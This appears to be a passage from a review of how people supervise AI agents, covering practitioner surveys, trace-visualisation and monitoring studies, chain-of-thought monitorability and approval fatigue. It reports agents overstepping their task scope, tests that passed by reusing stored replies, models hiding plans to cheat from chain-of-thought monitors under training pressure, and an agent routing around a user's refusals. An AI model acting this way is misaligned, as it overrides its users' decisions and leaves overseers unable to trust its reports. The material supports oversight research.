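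Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 74% said they review the agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they check its reasoning or logs. But 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said following the reasoning closely made a person "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they check.

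People who skip an agent's reasoning don't necessarily trust it. About 63% of respondents doubted that agents do what they claim to do. When asked what they would like to see, 58% chose lasting records such as audit logs, and 46% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too. No permission check would have stopped the agent, because it had stayed within its permissions, but a list of changed files would have made the problem easy to see.

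### Linking each choice to its evidence

Designers have begun to build displays that start with an overview and let the supervisor open any part of it. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such display, Trace2Flow, with 20 regular users of AI agents. Trace2Flow turns a finished trace into a graph in which each box is a step and each line shows where a step's data goes next. The user can open a box to see the step's inputs and outputs, or run the step again.

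Participants judged whether an agent had completed a task successfully. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and in 7 of 23 without it (30%). The benefit depended on the kind of error.

| What had gone wrong | Right without the graph | Right with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The request mixed up which articles to post to colleagues and which to file in a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
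| The request left out a separate list for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the list of old reviews but didn't use it to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent took a fictional place in a job applicant's CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

In the first two cases, the graph had a line going to the wrong place or a missing branch. In the last, the agent took the right steps in the right order, and only someone who questioned the place name could find the mistake.

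Accuracy also varied with how people checked. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources with each other, such as the request with the output, were right in 17 of 23. But participants chose their own method, so those who compared sources may have done well for other reasons too.

A more serious weakness is that every run in the experiment contained an error, so someone who called them all failures would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't establish whether the graph helped people tell good runs from bad or just made them more suspicious. In terms of the team-accuracy formula, Wu and colleagues measured the share of errors caught but not the share of correct outputs wrongly rejected.

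A graph of all the steps still leaves the supervisor to work out which ones matter. Suppose an agent analysing a survey drops every incomplete record. That may be reasonable, but it changes which people the conclusion describes, and the user might well have chosen differently. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose a way to find such choices:

1. Software divides the record of the agent's work into small pieces and notes where each came from.
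2. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity, for example a user's demand, the agent's action and its response.
3. It gathers related activities together and links them where the record shows a connection.
4. A second AI model, the monitor, compares the result with the user's requirements. It lists the choices that the user should verify, with the evidence for each.

The first three steps follow fixed rules and use no language model, so the supervisor can trace each piece of evidence back to the original record.

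One of the tests used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. Eight AI models acted as monitors and saw only what came before the objection. All eight cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the organised record than with the raw one. The best models improved from 55% to 61%, so even they cited no correct evidence in nearly four sessions out of ten. Longer sessions were harder to monitor. With the raw record, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third.

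Sun and colleagues also describe five research tasks in which the method revealed a hidden problem. In one, an agent's tests of its connection to an online service passed because they reused stored replies and never contacted the service. A supervisor who reads "connection tests passed" has no reason to suspect that.

Sun and colleagues did not run a controlled test with human supervisors, so nobody knows yet how many more errors people would catch with a list of flagged choices. Such a list could even do harm if it looks complete but isn't, as the fault diagrams with missing categories did. Sun and colleagues' figures suggest the list will often be incomplete.

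### Does the stated reasoning reflect what the model did?

A trace usually combines a record of the agent's actions with the model's explanations of them. Ordinary software can log the actions, such as which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, but the model writes the explanations, and they may be wrong. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a task, can still be very useful, because models sometimes write there that they are about to cheat.

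In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that reading the chain of thought has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour. They warn that it may stop working as training methods and data change, or even as models keep growing.

Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence of its intentions. If a developer penalises the model during training whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing the plan down. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a little of this pressure made agents more capable and better behaved, but under too much of it, they learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate.

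A developer could also do this by accident, if a penalty meant for shortcuts in the work also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model might then discuss fewer shortcuts openly and take more without mentioning them. To anyone who read only the reasoning, this would look like a great improvement. The OpenAI researchers therefore suggest that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if this means giving up some of the gains.

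The effect on a supervisor is easy to work out. Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks, both before and after such training, but the share of shortcuts that it leaves unmentioned rises from 10% to 30%. If the supervisor reads a chain of thought that mentions no shortcut, the chance that the model took one anyway is:

before: (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

after: (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

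Clean reasoning is still a good sign in this example, but agents whose reasoning looks clean have now taken a shortcut about three times as often. If an agent openly admits to a shortcut, the supervisor has as much reason to step in as before.

Penalties meant for another purpose can also make reasoning harder to read. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to track a series of coin flips. When it was penalized for long reasoning, it began using abbreviations that readers could not interpret with certainty. The paper offers a framework for predicting which rewards will have this effect, so that developers can avoid the unnecessary ones.

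Newer models may need to write down less of their reasoning. According to the commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI's Astra can do much more than its predecessor without any written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's alignment researchers describe measuring how readable their models' reasoning is by default. They also think developers should prepare to lose the ability to monitor it.

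Supervisors should use an agent's stated reasoning as a guide to what to check. If an agent writes that it ran the tests, the command log can show whether it did, just as a shopping cart can show how many items an agent ordered. The log shows that an agent left out some records, but not why.

### Constant attention or selective review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build and use agents makes supervision worse over time. Agents produce more than anyone can follow and keep asking for approval, so people approve without thinking and lose the skills they would need to object. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, with the addition that developers may use people's approvals to train the next model. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim,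 which will make the next supervisor even less attentive.

This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and don't measure it. Much of their evidence for lost skills comes from other kinds of automation or from people writing and studying with chatbots. The three agent experiments described here each followed people for a single session, so they can't show whether supervisors get worse over months.

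Dhanorkar and colleagues see the developers' shortcuts more favourably, as necessary adaptations to systems that nobody can follow in full. Lack of time alone is a strong reason for these shortcuts. Dissanayake's participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a defect, and at that rate reviewing 20 runs would take 3.6 hours. A developer with one hour could either spend three minutes on each run, which is probably too little to find a silent defect, or review five runs properly.

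Selective review works only if the developer selects the right five runs. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 77% already check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. That is sensible, but the billing code that ignored refunds would have looked routine. Developers should also review runs where the tests cover little or the request left important choices open, plus a few chosen at random to find problems the other criteria miss.

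The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also treat attention as scarce. They recommend that agents present related actions together for review and stop for explicit approval only before consequential steps. To keep supervisors alert, they suggest having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to measure how many of them supervisors catch, and having people regularly do the work without AI. This last measure is the most important for selective review, because someone who sees only the hard cases must still know the work well enough to judge them.

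They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Participants improved in Dissanayake's second round, which gives the objection some support, although they learned within the hour which of their solutions had failed.

Approval requests are the weakest part of the proposed remedies. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be fine, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Letting people write rules in advance blocked even fewer of these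 actions. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", which returned the decision to the same busy person.

Limits set in advance avoid this problem. An agent that can reach only one folder cannot damage the others, however tired its supervisor is. It can still do the wrong thing inside that folder, and if someone refuses a request, it may look for another way to reach the same end. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals.
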